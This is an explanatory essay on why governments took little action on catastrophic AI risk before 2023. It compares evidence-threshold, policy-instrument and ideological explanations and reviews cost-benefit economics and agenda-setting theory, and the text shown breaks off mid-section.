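# Evidence standards, missing policy instruments and government inaction on catastrophic AI risk before 2023

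## The question and the three explanations

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Stephen Hawking and several leading AI researchers were publicly warning about it by 2014, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts. Governments began to publish national AI strategies in 2017, and dozens had one by the end of 2022. These strategies dealt with growth, research, skills and ethics, and almost no government had a measure aimed at catastrophic risk.

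People who study AI policy disagree about why governments failed to act on catastrophic AI risk before 2023. Some blame procedure, because governments wanted present evidence and tested remedies and nobody could supply either. Others think that commitments to growth, light regulation and national rivalry had ruled out action before anyone looked at the evidence.

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 49 countries with a national AI strategy by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022. They read 74 strategies in English and coded what each one contained. Support for national AI research appeared in 71, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. National security was a goal in only 15, and fewer than 30 emphasized legislation and regulation.

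Faveri and Bhasin's list of categories has no entry for catastrophe. The closest are general ones such as "safe and responsible AI". The researchers built the list from the documents, adding a category when they found a pattern, so the gap suggests that catastrophe was not a recurring theme, though some strategies may still mention it. The totals also extend beyond the period in question, because only 51 of the 74 strategies date from 2017 to 2022.

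Canada and the United States fit this pattern. Canada's 2017 strategy, the first national AI strategy anywhere, came with 125 million Canadian dollars and, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), concentrated on the AI workforce, research hubs and a leading voice on the ethical and legal side of AI. The US National AI Initiative Act took effect on 1 January 2021. According to the OECD, its aims are leadership in research, trustworthy AI, a prepared workforce and coordination between agencies. When Harris (2021) surveyed the debate for the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress were discussing bias, ethics, jobs, technical standards and research funding.

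There was at least one partial exception. The forum question *Why do governments refer to existential risks* identified the UK's National AI Strategy as the first government document its writer had seen that voiced concern about the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI system under human control. The exception is only partial because voicing concern falls short of adopting a measure.

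### Terms

Evidence-based policy is the norm that government action should rest on observed effects and tested remedies. The evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence a government requires before it will act. People can agree on the norm and still disagree about the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes those who invoke the norm in AI debates as a mixed group of politicians, academics and investors who are all reluctant to adopt "highly committal policy absent compelling evidence".

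A speculative risk is one with no past cases from which to calculate its probability. Such a risk may still be real. Officials have used the word in roughly this sense. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, refers to "longer-term speculative risks".

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up the effects of a policy in money, discounted over time so that later effects count for less, to see whether it does more good than harm. Analysts weight an uncertain effect by its probability: a 10% chance of a loss counts as a tenth of that loss. For a measure against a catastrophe the sum is

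net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

where p₀ is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss and C the cost of the measure. An analyst with no figure for p₀ doesn't know how much there is to gain. An analyst with no figure for p₁ doesn't know how much of that gain the measure would deliver, and may not even know whether p₁ is lower than p₀ or higher. Not knowing whether a measure would make the outcome better or worse is sign uncertainty.

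A policy instrument is a concrete measure a government can use, such as a licence, a reporting duty or an export control. Policy writers often call it a "lever". *The Policy Playbook*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, covers 15 that governments can use to drive innovation, hold back adversaries or promote safe deployment.

### The evidence threshold was too high for this risk

The best case for this explanation comes from people who think the threshold was right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can use past cases, such as drivers of the same age in the same city, but human extinction through AI has no such cases. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers can extrapolate the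 frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of losing control over a machine.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is to rely on judgement. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3% and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%, although participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The most worried quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, at least a hundred times the figure given by the least worried quarter of the forecasting specialists. Track records can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other identical except for never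 giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart under a standard scoring rule would take about a hundred million forecasts.

They also add the political premise that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who accepted all of this would have set catastrophic AI risk aside even if they had no hostility to regulation.

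A rough multiplication shows how much the threshold matters. With eight billion people alive, a 12% chance of extinction means nearly a billion expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Even the lower figure would put the subject near the top of any government's list of priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, which is why they care whether officials admit such estimates as evidence at all.

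Casper and colleagues describe the same mechanism as a fault, because a government that relies on existing evidence will focus on harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. But most of the calls for evidence they quote, including the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill, date from 2024, so these can't show what officials were thinking in 2018.

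They also distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it, for instance by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. This distinction weakens the explanation, because thin evidence may be a reason to delay a ban but is hardly a reason to delay a register, which costs little and produces the missing evidence. A high evidence threshold therefore explains the absence of bans much better than the absence of reporting duties.

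If the evidence threshold explains the inaction, governments of any party should also neglect other risks with equally thin evidence. It would count against this explanation if a government spent freely on another unprecedented danger, or if neglect changed with the party in power.

### No instrument was available

An official who accepted the 3% figure would still have had to decide what to do about it. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) take from political science the idea that a bad situation becomes a policy problem only when the public finds it intolerable, government can do something about it, and people regard it as government's business. The literature they reviewed proposed a complete moratorium on research into human-level AI, an international treaty, a worldwide surveillance regime to catch rogue projects, and review boards at universities. They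 concluded that many ideas of this kind were politically hopeless or had no workable mechanism for reaching their goal. Their verdict is more telling because both wanted action on AI risk.

The problem was worse because officials could not tell whether restricting AI development would raise or lower the risk. Advocates of restriction believe it would lower the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it would probably raise it, and there was no tested case to settle the disagreement.

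But governments had plenty of tools. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten that the US government already had under existing law, from research funding and visa rules to secrecy orders on patents. The government was already using three of them (research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls) on AI or the chips it needs. However, the paper was about national security, and the motives it lists include strengthening American industry and denying technology to a rival, but not preventing a catastrophe. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence, but Fischer and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to imagine why or how the government would apply it to AI.

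This may mean that the tools existed but nobody could see how they related to the risk. It may also mean that nobody looked for a connection, because governments wanted the tools for other purposes.

A more recent critic, the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues in the 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will* that governments and companies ignore even the obvious measures. For example, experts have for years recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the United States has still not made this compulsory. The author acknowledges an interest, since CeSIA works to persuade policymakers. The post is also about 2026, and part of it supports the explanation it attacks. It quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who five years earlier had thought the problem needed some fundamental insight and now sees a list of about 40 fairly easy things to do. Those steps are more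 for companies than for governments. Still, if a specialist had no such list in about 2021, it is not surprising that ministries had none.

If missing policy instruments explain the inaction, officials should show little interest in the risk until a usable instrument exists, and more afterwards. One such instrument is a compute threshold, which attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If concern came first and drove governments to invent the instruments, that would count against this explanation.

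### Ideology decided

The ideological explanation is that prior political commitments decided what governments did, rather than evidence or missing instruments. Its best evidence is a double standard about predictions. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers declined to legislate at first because "rushing to legislate too early" might burden business. The document also forecasts that under the right conditions AI "will transform all areas of life", and announces hundreds of millions of pounds in public money for computing power. The burden of regulation and the transformation were both predictions. In the United States, White House guidance from late 2020 recommended a non-binding approach with, at most, "narrowly tailored" rules, according to the German Marshall Fund (2023). Opponents of slowing AI down told Congress, in Harris's summary, that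 AI would make lives safer, healthier and more productive.

A fair comparison has to recognize that some of the benefits in the British paper had already happened, such as the prediction of almost every known protein structure by the company DeepMind. A double standard also isn't necessarily a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor openly defend one, arguing that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That principle would excuse a government for demanding more evidence before a ban than before doing nothing, but not for spending public money on benefits that nobody had demonstrated. Subsidies are therefore a better test for bias than speeches.

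Companies can make the same demand for proof to protect their commercial interests. Casper and colleagues describe how industry used calls for more research to delay regulation in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Perry and Uuk cite a 2018 warning by the researcher Seth Baum that doubt about superintelligence could be exploited in a similar way. Documents alone may not show which explanation applies, because an official who is stalling will write much the same memo as one who asks for evidence in good faith.

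National rivalry is another version of the argument. According to Sears (2023), as summarised in the online essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, governments that treat a threat to all humanity as a matter of national security tend to leave it unaddressed and often make it worse. The strategies give this only weak support, because just 15 of the 74 list security as a goal, although Faveri and Bhasin point out that separate documents may cover security.

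The UK is also a difficult case for the explanation based on ideology. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British approach shifted after new generative models produced a sense of crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. The Conservatives were in office before and after the shift. A fixed ideology should not change that quickly, though the way ministers frame a subject evidently can.

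If ideology explained the inaction, governments with the same evidence and policy instruments would act differently depending on their politics. They would also demand strong evidence of risks but little evidence of promised benefits.

### How the explanations combine

The three explanations are compatible and can reinforce one another. A government may set a high evidence threshold because it favours light regulation. The high threshold then discourages people from designing policy instruments, and without one such as a reporting duty, the government does not get the evidence it requires.

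The claim under test is that inaction was *purely* ideological, which implies that governments would have behaved the same way even with solid evidence and a workable policy instrument. Showing that ideology had some influence does not establish this. New evidence or a new instrument would refute the claim for a particular government if it clearly changed what that government did while its politics stayed the same.

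Timing matters to all of this, because an explanation has to fit the quiet years as well as the sudden activity of 2023.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hawking and AI researchers warn of the risk | Brookings |
| October 2016 | White House report on the future of AI | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2017 | Canada publishes the first national AI strategy | Faveri and Bhasin |
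| Late 2020 | White House guidance to federal agencies on AI | German Marshall Fund |
| 1 January 2021 | US National AI Initiative Act becomes law | OECD |
| End of 2022 | 68 countries have national strategies | Faveri and Bhasin |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Companies release prominent generative AI models | Cheung |
| March 2023 | Open letter asks laboratories to pause large AI experiments | Brookings |
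| 29 March 2023 | UK white paper on AI regulation | UK government |
| May 2023 | Public statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Brookings |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 on AI | Casper and colleagues |

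## Economic theory: what cost-benefit analysis says about an unlikely catastrophe

Under cost-benefit analysis, an improbable danger can still justify government spending, because a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can be a large expected loss. Most economists who have done this calculation for global catastrophes conclude that governments spend too little on them. It is less clear whether anyone can supply the probabilities and losses that the calculation requires.

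### The expected-benefit rule

The net-benefit formula requires analysts to express the loss in money. Economists start from what people will pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That sum is the value of a prevented fatality, which American agencies call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Analysts get such figures from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs.

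The benefit of a measure against a catastrophe is then

expected benefit = Δp × N × V ÷ (1 + r)^t

where Δp is the reduction in probability, N the number of people the catastrophe would kill, V the value of a prevented fatality, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until the harm. The measure breaks even when this equals its cost C, which happens at

break-even Δp = C × (1 + r)^t ÷ (N × V)

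Without discounting, a measure breaks even if it reduces the probability of death by its cost divided by the total value of the lives it protects. A measure that costs $1 billion and protects 330 million Americans, with each life valued at $7 million, breaks even if it lowers the probability of their deaths by 1 in 2.3 million.

The second formula includes only the change in risk, not the total. The total still limits how much a measure can reduce risk, because it can't remove more risk than there is.

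### Shulman and Thornley's sum for the United States

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's figure for AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe.

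If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

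They then propose a package of measures for the US government. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

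1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 points × 5/9, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its costs by almost $250 billion, even though the analysts used the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate, and gave no weight to foreigners. With inputs they consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

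The ordinary cost-benefit argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley stress this because many advocates of action are longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. They say longtermist reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject a government that acted on it.

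The calculation is less persuasive as an argument about AI, though, because pandemic measures account for about 94% of the itemised cost and AI for at most $10 billion. The pandemic measures can also be justified by their benefits against pandemics alone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost. An official could therefore accept nearly the whole package without having a view on AI.

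On the same harsh assumptions, the AI portion would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The calculation does not show that safety research would achieve even this small reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points for the whole package by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption without supporting it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. On the harsh assumptions the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by only half as much as they suppose.

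### Harms 10, 30 and 100 years away

Discounting matters little for a harm ten years away and enormously for one a century away. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency discounts at 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. Here is what $100 of future harm counts for today at each rate:

| Yearly rate | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
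|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $82 | $55 | $14 |
| 3% | $74 | $41 | $5 |
| 7% | $51 | $13 | $0.12 |

At a 7% discount rate, the $400 billion package would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points if the danger were ten years away, by 0.24 points if it were 30 years away, and by 27 points if it were 100 years away. The last reduction is impossible because the initial risk is only 17%.

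Officials in 2022 could have consulted a survey from that year in which AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Discounting a loss at 7% a year over those 37 years reduces it to about 8% of its size. Even so, at $7 million per life, a 1% chance of losing all 330 million Americans in 2059 would be an expected loss of $1.9 trillion in 2022 terms. Discounting could justify neglecting the risk only for someone who used a high rate and thought the danger was most of a century away.

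### When the worst outcomes dominate

The calculations so far treat the size of the loss as known. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, studied what happens when it is deeply uncertain. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts from the difference between thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions. The probability of extreme outcomes drops off very fast in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but slowly in a fat-tailed one.

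An analyst who uses a bell curve has to estimate its width from limited data. Because the true width is uncertain, the analyst must average over many possible curves, including some very wide ones, and the average has fat tails. More data improves estimates of the middle of the distribution but does little for the extremes, because extreme events rarely appear in the data.

In Weitzman's model, outcomes become less likely as they get worse, but under standard assumptions about risk aversion, the harm from losing one more unit of consumption rises faster than the probability falls. Extreme outcomes therefore dominate the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, which has no finite limit. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". In practice, if an appraisal leaves out the worst cases, its result depends on where it sets the cutoff.

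To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and links it to a number, λ, which works like the value of a prevented fatality but for a whole civilization, measured in years of consumption. With a common assumption about risk aversion, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of the worst outcome works out as

share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

If q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, the share is 83%. With the same q, the share is 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly the ordinary figure for one person's life, but nobody knows the right λ for a civilization.

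Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes, but considered climate change more worrying than the rest. He also objected to treating small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. Appraisers do this when they add up only the effects they can quantify.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem rested on very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simpler version in which, as consumption c approaches zero, its probability density shrinks like c^k and well-being falls like −c^(1−α), where α measures aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite as long as k + 2 − α is above zero. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 it is finite, and with k = 1 and α = 3.5 it is infinite. A fat tail is therefore not enough, because the theorem also requires zero consumption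 to be infinitely bad. In that case, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also examined falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that severe collapses were fairly common, but the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply.

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) had already answered an earlier version of these points. An economist can always remove the infinity by capping the loss, but the result is a large number that depends on the cap.

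For AI, the infinity matters less than either paper might suggest, because counting lives at a fixed value caps the loss at that value times the whole population. Nordhaus's historical data don't help either, since past wars and commodity slumps are little guide to losing control of a machine. His observation that the dismal theorem contains no policies is more relevant. Spending on a catastrophe is justified only to the extent that it changes the catastrophe's probability or severity, so an asteroid that nothing can stop should not affect what a government does, however terrible the impact would be.

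### Posner and Sunstein on worst cases

Economists and lawyers were doing such calculations well before the first national AI strategy. The American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner's book examines asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and argues that all four deserve more attention and that cost-benefit analysis can usefully assess them.

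Posner also worked backwards from actual spending to the probability that would justify it, which avoids having to choose a probability. In his asteroid example, reported by the American magazine Reason, he put the loss from a strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. American spending on the problem made sense only if the yearly chance of such a strike was 1 in 769 million, but astronomers put it between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. The implied budget is about $4 million a year, against an expected annual loss of $30 million to $60 million. The comparison works because astronomers have a defensible estimate of the probability.

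Posner's calculation for a particle accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, is far less convincing. Some people feared that the collider might produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such fears, recounts how Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion, half of it a "crude adjustment" for future lives. Posner valued the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, a figure admittedly "plucked" out of the air. The result was a net loss of $100 million, which suggested that the experiment might not be worth running, but a high enough estimate of the benefits would have reversed that conclusion.

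The legal scholar Cass Sunstein moves away from full cost-benefit analysis when nobody can assign probabilities to a possible catastrophe. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he then favours "a large margin of safety", accepts weaker evidence of danger than usual, and asks regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve their goal. His approach would have supported inexpensive precautions against AI risk, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend, and precautions can create dangers of their own.

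The same method can also support doing nothing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a critic, McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk because regulation would delay its extraordinary benefits. Those delayed benefits belong in C and can be very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) tries to weigh them. It assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and finds that society should still build it only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. By contrast, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) recalls an earlier model in which people could sensibly accept fairly large risks if AI also lengthened their lives. But the loss from delay counts mainly against bans and pauses, because a research grant or a reporting duty delays very little.

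### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the cost-benefit calculation but reject the probability estimates used in it, because forecasters have no past cases, tested model or track record to support them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare some uses of these estimates to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists.

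They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. Scoring rules can also inflate estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, but overstating the probability of a rare event brings almost no penalty. A forecaster who is unsure therefore does best to report the upper end of the range.

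These are reasons to discount the estimates, though Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low. The lack of past cases doesn't imply a low figure either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

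Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of their three, and acknowledge that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of a question changed slightly. They argue that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. Whether that argument works depends on what the measure costs.

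#### Ranges and break-even analysis

One way to handle an unreliable probability is to give a range instead of a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper (Lohn, 2026), illustrates this with a die. An observer has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least one in six and at most four in six. The gap between the two fractions measures the observer's ignorance, which a single figure such as one in three would hide.

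Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. An official would want to know whether a forecaster who says 25% has strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

Under the break-even formula, the range of probability estimates matters much less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. For a catastrophe ten years away, under the harsh assumptions used earlier, a $10 billion research programme breaks even if it lowers the probability by 0.0015 percentage points. That is 1.5% of the total risk the sceptics estimate and a far smaller share of the worried group's estimate, so people who disagree by a factor of 250 could both support the programme. A restriction that cost the economy $1 trillion would need a reduction of 0.15 points, which is more than the sceptics' entire estimate but under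 1% of the worried group's. Whether the restriction is justified therefore depends on which estimate is used, and the objection that nobody can defend such an estimate applies fully.

One weakness of break-even analysis is that almost any measure passes it. With 330 million lives at stake, a $1 million scheme against alien invasion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 2.3 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor use alien invasion as an example of a danger that governments sensibly spend little time on. Nobody can tell a reduction of 1 in 65,000 from no reduction, or from a small increase. A low break-even threshold is therefore useful only if officials have some reason to think the measure works.

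#### Waiting for better information

An official might also decide to wait for better evidence. Waiting makes sense when the expense it may save is larger than the expected loss from acting too late. Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* applies this test to climate change, where the result depends on whether people can learn fast enough and then reverse the damage. Weitzman considered "wait and see" a gamble because about 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air in a hundred years.

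It is much less clear how the argument applies to AI. A government can withdraw a badly designed rule, though it can't always recover the lost time or investment, but extinction and some forms of loss of control are irreversible. The value of information can justify delaying either the rule or the technology. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the damage it might do is irreversible.

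Under either view, cost-benefit analysis supports paying for information about the risk, such as by requiring monitoring, testing and reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and a policymaking process that responds to new evidence. Their objection is strong against costly restrictions justified only by a contested probability, but it is a poor reason to spend nothing.

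### How much does an instrument lower the probability?

All of these calculations depend on Δp, the measure's effect, whose value economists have had to assume. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction through AI, even on AI experts' lowest estimates of the risk. But that figure assumes the risk is removed completely, which no known instrument does.

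Jones tries to account explicitly for how well spending reduces the risk. The model was inspired by the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of around 0.3%. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

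Spending 15.8% of GDP a year isn't justified under the ordinary expected-benefit rule. Ten years at that rate would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would reduce the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the cost of one year of spending but the effect of ten. With Jones's own assumption about effectiveness, the optimal spending under the ordinary rule would be zero.

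Shulman and Thornley start from a similar danger, a 1% chance of death per American per decade, and conclude that the government should spend $400 billion. They differ from Jones mainly in how much they assume spending reduces risk. On Jones's assumption, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum, spread over three dangers, would lower risk by 0.1 points, 20 times as much.

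It is hard to see how anyone could have measured a policy's effect on AI risk. A reader commenting below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained part of the difficulty. For asteroids, an analyst can work out the risk if people do nothing, then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk and AI companies also try to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. To estimate what a licence or a reporting duty would add, an analyst would have to know how much safety work companies would have done without it.

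## Political science and experiments: do officials neglect problems that have no remedy?

Some political scientists think officials take up a problem when someone can show them what to do about it. They would expect officials to avoid AI catastrophe simply because nobody can show that any policy instrument would make it less likely. The idea is much older than AI policy, and experiments on legislators and survey participants have tested parts of it.

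### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known version of this idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who sought to explain in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He started from the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding exist independently and combine unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts.

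Kingdon described three parallel streams. In the problem stream, people come to believe government should deal with a situation, often after a major event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals, and the strongest are well thought out, technically workable and easy to carry out. The political stream contains whatever gives politicians a reason to act or hold back, such as the national mood. A decision becomes likely when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window.

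A proposal may need to be ready before a problem gets attention. Most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another subject before officials can work out options from scratch, so only people who already have a plan can use a window.

In January 2005, for example, experts were calling the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control (Healy and Malhotra, 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*). Engineers already knew how to strengthen levees, so the state could act as soon as voters cared. Attention didn't last, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and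 floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection the top concern.

Kingdon's account explains the lack of measures against catastrophic AI risk better than it explains how little governments said about the risk. A government can discuss a danger, commission a study or list it in a strategy without having a remedy, so the lack of one doesn't fully explain why most national strategies before 2023 gave catastrophe little or no space.

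Before 2023, no disaster had forced AI onto the agenda, few workable proposals existed, and many governments had promised light regulation. Kingdon's framework would predict inaction from any one of these conditions, so researchers can't use it to tell which of them mattered. To find out, they would need a case in which only one of the conditions held.

Political scientists have similar complaints about how their colleagues use the framework. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and report the criticism that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. When the terms are loosely defined, someone who already knows that a policy failed can nearly always find that one of the streams was missing.

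### When a difficulty becomes a problem

Aaron Wildavsky, a founder of policy analysis, went further than Kingdon. In *Policy Analysis is What Information Systems are Not* (1979), he argued that a difficulty is a problem only if someone can do something about it and the attempt is worth the trouble. He considered being unable to go to Mars a longing, not a problem. By this definition, catastrophic AI risk was not yet a policy problem in 2018, however likely the catastrophe was.

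But Wildavsky was defining good analysis, not reporting how officials behave. The same passage says the analyst's task is to create problems that an organization can solve. By that definition, a danger without a remedy is unfinished work, and a government with analysts could have assigned some of them to find one. The remedy doesn't have to be complete, either. In an introduction to the 2018 reissue of Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, B. Guy Peters includes among Wildavsky's lessons the idea that policies rarely solve a problem and at best make it less bad. A requirement to report large training runs could have met that standard.

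Wildavsky also argued that a solution has to belong to an organization, whose incentives supply the will to act. If he is right, the lack of an instrument and the lack of political will are hard to separate even in principle. For example, a department whose job is to promote the technology industry has little reason to design a licence for it.

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control", in which people can't predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they can see them, the technology is too embedded to control easily. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes a shorter version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the later difficulty to groups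 that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue.

Collingridge's dilemma supports the explanation based on evidence more than the one based on instruments. Early in a technology's development, a government has the means to steer it but no clear reason to do so. This resembles the position Fischer and colleagues described in 2021, when the US government had ten usable powers over AI but had not connected them with catastrophe.

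Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to keep technologies easy to change instead of trying to predict their effects better. A government that followed this advice in 2018 might have funded the ability to monitor and halt large training runs before it knew whether it would need to. The dilemma therefore does not justify waiting, and waiting is worse when a catastrophe would be irreversible than it is for the harms Collingridge had in mind, which are hard but possible to correct.

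### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, two political scientists tested how American state legislators respond to messages about AI. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 legislators, sending each one of six messages at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

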